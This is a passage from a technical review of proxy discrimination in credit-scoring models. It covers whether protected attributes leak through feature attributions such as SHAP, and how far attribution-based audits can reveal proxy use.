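### Proxy use inside a model

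*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines *proxy use* as the presence in a model of an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and whose result influences the output.

The focus on intermediate computations matters when a model uses only part of the information in a feature. Suppose a town has 100 equally large postcodes, 50 inhabited only by one ethnic group and 50 only by another. One lender approves applicants from all of the first group's postcodes and none of the second's. Another lender approves applicants from 25 postcodes of each group. Both lenders use postcode, which reveals everyone's ethnicity, but only the first lender's list of approved postcodes separates the groups.

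To capture this difference, Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions:

$$d(P,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(P \mid Z) + H(Z \mid P)}{H(P,Z)}$$

P is the result of the intermediate computation and Z is the protected attribute. H(P | Z) is the remaining uncertainty about P for someone who knows Z, and H(P, Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The first lender's list has an association of 1 with ethnicity, because each determines the other. The second lender's list has an association of 0. The full postcode scores only 0.15, because knowing someone's ethnicity reveals little about which of the 100 postcodes they live in.

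Influence is the probability that a decision changes when the computation's result for one randomly chosen person replaces the result for another, with everything else held fixed:

$$\iota = \Pr\bigl[\hat{y}(x, P(x)) \neq \hat{y}(x, P(x'))\bigr]$$

Here x and x′ are two random people and ŷ is the decision. A model has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* if some intermediate computation has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

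This definition can identify the pair of school features as a proxy for sex. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for attending Hill School and one for leaving before 2000, and approves only those with two points. Men have either two points or none and every woman has exactly one, so everyone the lender approves is a man. You can tell a person's sex from the total, which has an association of 0.67 and an influence of 0.375. The association is below 1 because you can't tell a man's total just from knowing his sex.

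It can also detect proxy use when approval rates are equal across groups. Suppose half the people in every neighbourhood want a loan. A bank makes offers only to people who want a loan in mostly white neighbourhoods, and only to people who don't want one in mostly black neighbourhoods. Both groups receive offers at the same rate, but the bank still treats them differently based on neighbourhood, which correlates with race.

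For weighted sums such as the loan formula, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, use simpler measures. Their intermediate computation P can contain any fraction of each term in the formula:

$$\text{association} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})}$$

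Assume that income, debt and postcode index vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that only the postcode index is correlated with ethnicity, at 0.6. The postcode term has an association of 0.36. The variance of the score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the influence of postcode is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. If the thresholds are 0.25 for association and 0.15 for influence, the formula has proxy use.

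If the lender raises the influence threshold to 0.2, the postcode term no longer qualifies by itself. But the postcode term plus a quarter of the income term has an association of 0.29 and an influence of 0.21, so the formula still has proxy use. It makes sense to count such mixtures because two features can form a strong proxy together when neither does alone. In this case, however, the added income carries no information about ethnicity and only pushes the influence over the threshold.

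The simpler measures also miss the school pair. Men and women both average one point, so neither the total nor any mixture of the two terms is correlated with sex. A difference between men and women appears only when the lender applies its two-point cut-off.

Even the original definition has an awkward consequence. Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have:

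- If a model's output depends on the protected attribute itself, that counts as proxy use.
- It still counts if the model infers the attribute perfectly from other inputs.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- If the inputs are independent of the attribute, there is no proxy use.

They prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have all four properties. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written. The formula "2 × income + postcode − postcode" always equals "2 × income", but it has proxy use if postcode tracks ethnicity, because changing one postcode term would change the result. An auditor also needs access to the program, and Yeom and colleagues think the original search takes too much computation for real-world models.

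If the lender's model doesn't use surnames, there is no proxy use of the surname in the table, however revealing it is. A credit score could satisfy both conditions, depending on the thresholds. If it does, Datta and colleagues would ask a person to judge whether the use is acceptable, for example because of a business need. Yeom and colleagues similarly let the analyst exempt an input whose use is justified.

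### Causes instead of correlations

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. A proxy is something that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and that we choose to label as a proxy because we think it should not affect the decision. Names and languages spoken at home are among their examples. A model is free of *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its outputs:

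$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

R is the model's output, and "do" means that someone sets the value of P rather than just observing it. The change includes any effects P has through other inputs. For example, suppose living in a better-rated neighbourhood makes it easier to find well-paid work, so each extra point on the postcode index raises income by 0.3. The original formula then gives a total effect of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 points.

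The second lender dropped postcode and uses 2 × income − debt, but postcode still has an effect of 0.6 on its score through income. If we label postcode as a proxy, the model discriminates by proxy without using postcode. Under the causal definition, the remedy is to put postcode back with a weight of −0.6, which cancels this effect. Satisfying this definition can therefore create proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it, because the added term tracks ethnicity and changes the score.

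Causal accounts also allow a protected attribute to affect a feature in ways that people accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues call such a feature a *resolving variable*. Their example is a historical case at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who regards the choice of department as a resolving variable won't object to that difference. A credit score could be a resolving variable or a proxy, depending on whether one accepts how ethnicity came to affect people's scores. People can use a causal diagram to make this disagreement explicit, but they can't settle it that way.

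The causal diagram may also be wrong, and it's often impossible to tell from the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different diagrams can produce identical data even though a model discriminates under only one of them.

Under a narrower causal definition, which Weerts and colleagues attribute to Prince and Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to that outcome. For example, an insurer might use membership of a support group for Huntington's disease because members tend to carry the gene that causes the illness. By contrast, if education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, an employer could use vocabulary to predict qualifications without using it as a proxy for religion, even though vocabulary and religion are correlated.

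This definition can be hard to apply, as with length of credit history. The feature is a proxy for age if it predicts repayment because older people have steadier incomes, but not if it does so because a longer history contains more evidence of how someone handles debt. Both explanations may be partly true. Sharma objects that such a definition ties the answer to a particular prediction task, so the same feature can be a proxy for one purpose and not for another. That is a drawback for a lender that wants a single list of prohibited features, but it is reasonable if the concern is why a particular model uses a feature.

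### Inextricable links in European law

EU law prohibits *direct discrimination*, the counterpart of disparate treatment, even when it is unintentional. Weerts and colleagues argue that using a proxy can count as direct discrimination if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic and significantly influences a decision to someone's disadvantage. The decision-maker generally cannot defend itself by showing that the proxy is useful. Weaker proxies fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, which allow such a defence.

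British courts have applied a strict version of this test, under which only people with the protected characteristic can be at a disadvantage. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule was not worded in terms of sex, but between the ages of 60 and 64 only men had to pay. EU courts have sometimes been more flexible, though they have also held that someone's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

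The postcode, surname and credit score in the table would all fail the strict test, because people outside the group share the same values. For length of credit history, the answer depends on what the lender does with it. A penalty for histories of more than 50 years would affect only older people. A penalty for short histories would affect many young people, but also older people who had recently arrived in the country. (US law treats age differently. The CFPB's rule allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age itself, provided that it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Showing that credit history is a proxy for age therefore doesn't show that a US lender may not use it.)

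The school pair would pass the strict test if the lender penalised applicants who left Hill School before 2000, since they were all men. Weerts and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a requirement to have attended a former boys' school and to be above a certain age excludes all women. They consider this requirement inherently discriminatory, although it also excludes men who went to other schools.

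It is unclear how complicated a combination of features the courts would accept as a proxy. A thorough search for such combinations also produces false alarms. A lender with 79 features, as in the Taiwanese credit-card data, has 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three to check, and some will probably appear to reveal a protected attribute by chance.

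## Whether a protected attribute can be recovered from an explanation

The refused applicant's postcode contribution of −0.8 is a clue to their ethnicity for anyone who knows the area, even without the application. *Attribute leakage* is the degree to which someone who sees only the explanation can infer the person's protected attribute. The basic test for it has three steps:

1. Collect explanations for people whose attribute is known.
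2. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the explanation alone.
3. Run the classifier on new people and compare its guesses with the truth.

Privacy researchers use this classifier to simulate an attack, and fairness researchers use almost the same one for audits. In both cases, the result means little until we know how well someone could guess the protected attribute without the explanation.

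### An attack and its base rates

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, ran the test as an attack on neural networks trained on four datasets: census incomes, COMPAS, law students' grades and credit card customers. They trained each network on 70% of the people in its dataset, trained the attack on half of the rest, and tested it on the other half. The explanations came from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two related methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP.

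They measured success with the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the attack is used to identify men, precision is the share of people labeled as men who actually are men, and recall is the share of all men who are labeled as men. When the networks received race and sex as inputs, the average F1 score was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. This is unsurprising because, if the loan formula added half a point for one ethnic group, everyone in that group would have one attribution for ethnicity and everyone else would have another.

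The attack still averaged 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex even when the networks never received either attribute. Duddu and Boutet conclude that removing the attributes doesn't prevent the attack.

But an F1 score of 0.83 can be worse than no attack at all. If a share p of people belong to the group that the attack looks for, labelling everyone as a member gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

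$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For p = 0.9 this is 0.95. Duddu and Boutet don't report the group shares, but these can be estimated from their results. On the credit data, for example, several attacks on race had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.70, the same as labelling everyone a member of a group with a 70% share. Strictly, 70% is an upper limit on p, because an attack can find every member and still rule out a few other people. The table compares the attack with labelling everyone a member, and with an earlier attack by Aalmoes and colleagues that used only the model's predictions.

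| Data and attribute | Implied share | F1, labelling everyone | F1, from explanations | F1, from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 |
| Census, sex | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Credit, race | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 |
| Credit, sex | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |
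| Law, race | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 |
| Law, sex | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |

Labelling everyone a member scores about 0.84 on average for race and 0.79 for sex, slightly better than the attack on explanations. Only the attack on sex in the census data clearly beats this baseline. When the attributes are not inputs, the attack on predictions averages 0.83 for race and 0.79 for sex, no worse than the attack on explanations, although Duddu and Boutet also say that explanations reveal more than predictions do.

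The explanations still contain some information about the protected attribute. With DeepLIFT on the census data, the attack labelled 90% of men as men, but only about 44% of women as men. For race in COMPAS, the attack on Integrated Gradients found 76% of the group and wrongly included at most about 56% of everyone else. The F1 score doesn't reveal the second result, because labelling everyone as part of the group scores just as well. Duddu and Boutet also chose the attack's cut-off to maximise F1, which favours labelling nearly everyone as part of the group when the group is large.

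The credit figures for race may describe a different attribute. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) chose attributes by the same procedure on what appear to be the same 30,000 Taiwanese records, and their second attribute was whether someone was under 40.

### What an explanation can add to the input

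If the attacker already has the whole application except for the protected attribute, the explanation cannot reveal anything more about someone outside the training data.

Let Z be the protected attribute, X the input and E the explanation. E depends on X, the fixed model, the reference and perhaps some random draws. Apart from X, none of these has anything to do with this person, so once we know X, E says nothing further about Z. In terms of mutual information, I(Z; E | X) = 0. We can split the information that X and E jointly carry about Z in two ways:

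$$I(Z;X) + I(Z;E \mid X) = I(Z;E) + I(Z;X \mid E)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the second term on the right can't be negative, so

$$I(Z;E) \le I(Z;X)$$

The explanation therefore carries no more information about the attribute than the input does. (The argument can fail for people in the training data, because the model itself may contain traces of their records.)

A weak attacker can still do better with the explanation than with the application alone. For the two schools that switched between boys and girls in 2000, a weighted sum of school and leaving period can't separate men from women. But if a model gives one point to anyone who left Hill School before 2000 or Lake School afterwards, and all applicants are the reference, both features have a SHAP value of 0.25 for every man and −0.25 for every woman. Even the simplest attacker can then tell them apart, because the model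 has already combined the features. A small decision tree could have combined them from the application.

This limit matters for Duddu and Boutet's second experiment, in which the attacker chooses the model's input and therefore already has it. They don't report the natural comparison, a classifier trained directly on the inputs. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) ask for this comparison and one with the group shares. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that researchers have also studied when attribute inference reduces to *imputation*, the ordinary statistical task of filling in a missing value from the known ones.

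Duddu and Boutet anticipate the objection that their attack only exploits correlations between the attribute and the other features. They reply that these correlations are low, averaging between −0.02 and 0.01, and infer that the model must have memorised private information. Allana and colleagues also rule out correlation as the cause, citing similar averages.

Low average correlations can't support that conclusion. Positive and negative correlations cancel in an average, and correlations between pairs miss combinations such as the two schools. The census data also contain at least one strong correlation, about 0.6 between being a husband and being a man, based on the counts of husbands. The reported correlations are also doubtful. Duddu and Boutet report 0.01 between sex and income in the census data, but Allana and colleagues found 0.22.

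Duddu and Boutet's own results show that these correlations are a poor guide to whether an attack can recover a protected attribute. In the COMPAS dataset, the average correlation between race and its Integrated Gradients attribution was −0.01. Yet when the model received race as an input, the attack recovered it from that attribution with an F1 score of 0.99.

Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the people in the test were not in the model's training data and the model was never given anyone's race or sex in this experiment. It could still have learned general patterns that make sex easier to infer, as in the school example.

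### Who learns something new

An explanation adds risk when someone sees it but not the input. The refused applicant already knows their own income and address, so they learn nothing new about themselves from their SHAP values. But the applicant might forward the letter to a broker, or the lender might send a file of SHAP values to a contractor. Oksuz and colleagues call this *secondary disclosure* and argue that explanations need the same protection as other personal data.

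A contractor who knows the loan formula's weights and reference can recover the entire application from its SHAP values. Dividing −1.0 by 2, −0.4 by −1 and −0.8 by 1 gives an income of −0.5, a debt of 0.4 and a postcode index of −0.8. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values allow this kind of recovery for linear regression. They also describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Luo's team submitted their own inputs, learned how inputs relate to explanations, and then estimated other people's inputs from the explanations those people received. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

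To isolate what the explanation adds, Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attacker with and without it:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

M is the success of attacker A, o the model's output, e the explanation, K the attacker's background knowledge and Q the number of queries allowed. The result depends heavily on K. The explanation doesn't improve the best attack available to a contractor who already has the application, but it can help a lot if the contractor knows only that the lender refused the loan. A letter that lists reasons without numbers reveals less, although "postcode" as the main reason for a refusal still suggests that the applicant lives in a low-rated neighbourhood.

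### Defences

Allana and colleagues tested three kinds of defence: training the model on synthetic records, training it with differential privacy, and adding noise to the finished explanations. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. They ran 352 attacks on the protected systems. At best, a defence reduced the risk by 49.47% while preserving the model's usefulness and the quality of its explanations.

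With differential privacy, the models were no longer useful. On the census data, their accuracy was at most 76.2%, compared with 84.6% without protection and 75.9% for always predicting the lower income bracket. They were also close to simple guessing on the COMPAS and hospital data, and worse than guessing on the credit data. A model that has learned almost nothing may well leak less through its explanations, but a lender would have no use for it. Differential privacy is also designed to protect people in the training data, whereas the refused applicant's explanation reveals facts about a new application.

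All the models in these experiments received the sensitive attributes as inputs, so the results don't show how well the defences work against leakage through proxies.

Adding noise leaves the model unchanged but makes explanations less stable. If the lender added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each SHAP value, postcode would replace income as the applicant's main reason about one time in four. The contractor could still estimate the postcode index to within about 0.2, so the noise would hide little if the index has a standard deviation of 1. Enough noise to hide the neighbourhood would make the order of the reasons close to random.

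Another proposal changes how the model uses its inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes five attacks on the explanations of a system that forecasts household energy use. One of them converts each feature's attribution into a share of the total and calculates the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i \tilde{\phi}_i \log \tilde{\phi}_i$$

When attributions have low entropy, a few features dominate. If those features are, say, the kettle and the oven's extractor fan, they could reveal a household's routines. The proposed defence trains the model to spread its attributions more evenly. This would be an odd remedy for a lender, because applicants who ask for the main reason for a decision benefit when one reason stands out.

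*Robust Privacy* instead protects the output by making it harder to narrow down a sensitive input from the model's decision. An explanation could undo this kind of protection. The loan formula refuses both the original applicant and the otherwise identical one with an income of −0.35, so the decision doesn't distinguish them, but an explanation that lists their income contributions, −1.0 and −0.7, does.

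Much of the other recent work concerns a different risk, that explanations reveal that someone was in the training data. *DeepLeak* (2026) tests for this leakage. Oksuz and colleagues report that its defences reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. Those figures don't measure how well the same defences would hide a person's race or sex.

### The same test as a fairness audit

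Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, use a classifier of this kind to audit the model. By their definition, a model achieves *equal treatment* if its explanations are statistically independent of the protected attribute:

$$S(f, X) \perp Z$$

S(f, X) is the full list of SHAP values. *Demographic parity* requires only that the scores be independent of the attribute, f(X) ⊥ Z. Equal treatment implies demographic parity because the score is the sum of the SHAP values plus a constant, so if the list is independent of the attribute, the score is too.

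The paper's audit tool is the *Equal Treatment Inspector*. The auditor splits the data into three parts, trains the model on the first, and trains the inspector on the second to predict each person's group from the SHAP values. The test statistic is the inspector's *AUC* on the third part, which is the probability that it scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. If explanations are independent of the group, the AUC is 0.5 for any inspector. The auditor then tests whether the measured value differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. An inspector that gives everyone the same label also has an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the groups' relative sizes, so AUC avoids the problem with F1.

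The inspector can detect differences between groups even when their scores have the same distribution. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the score is x₁ + x₂. In one group, x₁ lies between −3 and −1, and x₂ is normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In the other group, the distributions of x₁ and x₂ are swapped. The score therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and the model achieves demographic parity.

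If the groups are equally large, both features average zero over everyone. With that average as the reference, the SHAP values are simply x₁ and x₂. The first SHAP value is always −1 or less in one group and almost always above −1 in the other, so the inspector can separate the groups almost perfectly. (Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own average instead. The distributions still differ, but only in shape, and a logistic regression would struggle to tell them apart.)

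The inspector can also avoid flagging group differences that are in the data but that the model doesn't use. In a simulation with 10,000 people, one of three features was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature, and stayed near 0.5 when it didn't. In the second case, a classifier trained on the raw inputs raised a false alarm.

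In a later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Mougan Navarro compares the inspector with a classifier that sees only the scores. The models used US census data to predict whether people had high incomes or commuted for more than 20 minutes.

| Task and groups | AUC from explanations | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income, Asian and "other" | 0.794 | 0.709 |
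| Income, white and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income, Black and mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Commute, Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |

Some gap in this direction is expected, since anyone with the SHAP values can add them up to get the score. The last row resembles the x₁ + x₂ example because the explanations distinguish the groups but the scores barely do. That inspector's result varied considerably between samples (standard deviation 0.052).

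An AUC of 0.6 can be convincing evidence of a difference between groups but of little use for inferring one person's group. With randomly assigned groups, the AUC was 0.501. For Black and mixed-race people, a separate test on the income data gave 0.598, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.586 to 0.610. At that AUC, an attacker with one explanation from each group would match them to the right groups only about 60% of the time.

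The AUC also doesn't measure how much a feature affects decisions. Suppose the lender's applicants come from two equally large ethnic groups, and only the postcode index differs between them, with a correlation of 0.6 between the index and group membership. If all the features are normally distributed within each group, the best possible inspector has an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that sees only the scores. If the lender then cuts the weight on postcode from 1 to 0.001, the AUC from the scores falls to 0.50, but the best inspector still reaches 0.86, because shrinking every postcode contribution by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

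In practice, the logistic regressions used as inspectors often penalise large weights, so they may miss such tiny contributions, and the result depends partly on the size of the penalty. They can also miss combinations of features, such as school and leaving year, because they use a weighted sum. An AUC of 0.5 from a simple inspector therefore doesn't establish equal treatment.

### Differences that may be legitimate

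An inspector can beat chance even when a lender applies the same formula to every applicant. The second lender scores everyone by 2 × income − debt. If average incomes differ between two ethnic groups, so do the average income contributions, and a good inspector will beat chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that such a result "proves that the model is treating groups differently", but it doesn't prove this in the ordinary sense of "treating".

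The objection applies to any feature the model uses whose distribution differs between groups, whether or not the feature is legitimate. If the model is a weighted sum of features, the SHAP values are just those features shifted and rescaled, so the audit checks whether the features differ between groups, not whether the model applies different rules to each group.

Mougan and colleagues found that education contributed strongly to unequal treatment in the income data and called it a "highly discriminatory proxy". Their result shows that the model's use of education helps to distinguish racial groups, but it can't establish whether education stands in for race or predicts income for reasons unrelated to race.

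Mougan Navarro's example of blind peer review has the same difficulty. If papers from one country are better on average than papers from another, quality will contribute differently to the decisions for the two countries. The review process will then fail the test, even though it seems a clear case of equal treatment because reviewers don't know an author's country.

One reply is that such differences are themselves unfair. Mougan Navarro argues that hiring someone for better grades is fair, but not if the grades depend on ethnicity. Someone who agrees can reasonably want an audit that flags every such difference. But their complaint is about how people came to have different grades, and the audit can't show whether ethnicity affected the grades or merely correlates with them. Calling the result "unequal treatment" by the model suggests a different fault, which an employer would try to correct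 differently.

Ferrara gives a better answer in the same thesis, though for a different test. He criticises demographic parity for flagging a model whose results correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education. The criticism applies at least as strongly to equal treatment, the inspector's criterion, because every model that violates demographic parity also violates equal treatment. Ferrara's alternative, CONDOR, audits rankings by adjusting both the ranking and the protected attribute for a list of task-relevant features, then testing whether the two are still associated.

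Suppose the first lender ranks applicants by the loan formula, the postcode index differs between ethnic groups, and the auditor lists income and debt as relevant. Applicants with the same income and debt can still rank differently because of their postcodes, so the ranking remains associated with ethnicity after adjusting for income and debt. The second lender's ranking depends only on income and debt, so no association remains after the adjustment, even if incomes differ between the groups. But if the auditor also lists postcode as relevant, the first lender passes too.

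## Whether an explanation shows that a proxy was used

The refused applicant's explanation shows a contribution of −0.8 for postcode and none for ethnicity. From this, an auditor can correctly conclude that the loan formula used postcode, but the formula ignored ethnicity only in the narrow sense that ethnicity isn't an input. With other models, or another version of SHAP, even the conclusion that the model used postcode can be wrong.

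### Large attributions and missing ones

Suppose the second lender, which scores applicants by 2 × income − debt, still feeds the postcode index into its model but gives it a weight of zero. Suppose also that income and the postcode index are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. If SHAP fills in missing incomes from all applicants, it assigns the postcode index an attribution of exactly zero.

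If the method fills in missing values from applicants with the same postcode, adding the postcode before the income lowers the expected score by 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and adding it afterwards changes nothing. Postcode gets the average of these two effects, −0.48, while income gets −0.52 and debt −0.40. This makes postcode the second-largest reason given for the refusal, although it played no part in the decision.

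*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies, the result can be technically correct and still mislead people about the source of discrimination. An auditor has to know how SHAP filled in the values of omitted features before treating a feature's large attribution as evidence that the model used that feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

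A missing attribution is even weaker evidence. Under the original loan formula, an applicant with an exactly average postcode index gets a postcode attribution of zero, although the formula uses postcode for everyone. Looking at many applicants solves that problem, but other features can still carry the same information as the missing one. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool that tests neural networks for bias, reports a SHAP importance of only 0.010 for race on the Adult census data. Yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of the other. The paper suggests that race acted through correlated features, which is plausible, but the two numbers don't establish it.

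Removing the protected attribute and retraining the model gives more information. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) did this with random forests that predicted high incomes from three US census datasets: Adult, California 2023 (203,278 people) and Louisiana 2023 (20,970 people). They explained 50 or 100 cases for each group and type of outcome. The second and third columns below show how much more often the model predicted a high income for men than for women, in percentage points. The last two show how much the average contribution of sex differed between men and women predicted to have a high income.

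| Data | Gap with sex as an input | Gap after removing sex | SHAP difference | LIME difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.5 | 15.2 | 0.014 | 0.132 |
| California | 10.8 | 6.4 | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Louisiana | 25.6 | 12.9 | 0.194 | 0.216 |

SHAP's difference for sex was smallest on the Adult data, even though the gap in predictions was larger there than in California, so it would have been misleading as a measure of unequal outcomes. But removing sex narrowed the gap by 1.3, 4.4 and 12.7 points across the three datasets, which ranks them in the same order as the SHAP differences. LIME instead ranked Adult above California. SHAP seems to have tracked how much the models relied on sex itself, though three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

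When the model was retrained on the Adult data without sex, the contributions of marital status and relationship rose. This is better evidence of a proxy than one large attribution, because the model relied more on features related to sex once sex was unavailable. However, the result describes the retrained model, not the original, and an auditor needs the training data to produce it. Papanikou and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked features from 500 cases and found that predictions fell faster than with a random ranking. They take this as evidence that the rankings can be trusted, but beating a random ranking is a weak test for an audit.

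### What the attributions leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone can infer from an attribution about how the model responds when one feature changes a little. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its attributions are additive (they sum to the output's difference from the reference).
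- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that the two can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

Five variants of the loan formula illustrate the difficulty. Each keeps the income and debt terms but replaces the postcode term with a different curve. The table gives the points an applicant gets from each curve at three values of the postcode index, and the curves are straight lines between those values. The reference is the average applicant, whose index is 0, and the refused applicant's index is −0.8.

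| Curve | Points at 0 | Points at −0.4 | Points at −0.8 | SHAP value | Effect of raising the index from −0.8 to −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| B | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

Curves A, B and C have the same SHAP value, but a slightly better postcode helps the applicant under A, makes no difference under B and hurts under C. Curves A and E have the same slope near the applicant but different SHAP values. This is because the SHAP value depends only on the two ends of the curve, and the effect of a slightly better postcode depends on the slope at the applicant's end.

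Now suppose an auditor has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether the score responds to small changes in postcode. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of a correct verdict for whichever responsive model the rule handles worst, and *specificity* the same for unresponsive models. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Curves A and B show why. If the rule outputs "responsive" with probability h when given −0.8, it is right about A with probability h and about B with probability 1 − h, so across the two curves it does only as well as a coin toss.

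The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference lies outside that small range. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with lines made of straight segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Weighted sums such as the loan formula don't, and dividing −0.8 by the distance from the reference recovers the formula's weight of 1 exactly.

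The result also describes the worst case across models, so it doesn't imply that attributions mislead half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attribution methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The tasks included telling whether moving a feature by up to 10% of its range had an unusually large effect on the output, and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

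An auditor can still conclude from postcode's SHAP value of −0.8 that the model uses postcode somewhere, as curves A, B and C all do. This holds if SHAP fills in missing features from all applicants and the calculation is exact, because a feature that the model ignores everywhere then gets zero. The theorem doesn't contradict this because it concerns the model's behaviour close to the applicant. A value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores postcode, since curves D and E also use postcode and it gets zero under both.

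### Signals that nobody was told to look for

In the cases so far, the auditor knew which feature to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model relies on something irrelevant and the person checking it doesn't know what.

Researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a signal to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

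When testers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, attribution methods usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from normal models, which didn't rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

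Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, from a method that ranks influential training images, or from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the user specifies. The table shows median ratings.

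| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the signal never clearly rejected the model that relied on it, and those who had been told did so only with TCAV. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for an unknown signal. That is fair if success means rejecting the model, but with SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the reliant model than for the normal one. These two methods may have raised some doubt without showing people what was wrong.

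*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Both results could be true, because an explanation can contain traces of a signal that people fail to notice.

Lending is easier in one respect, because an auditor can read the word "postcode" in a list of reasons without having to spot a faint tag. A proxy made up of several innocent-looking features is more like the tag. An example is the two schools and the leaving year that together reveal an applicant's sex. The list would name the school and the year, but an auditor who didn't know the schools' history would have no reason to connect them with sex.

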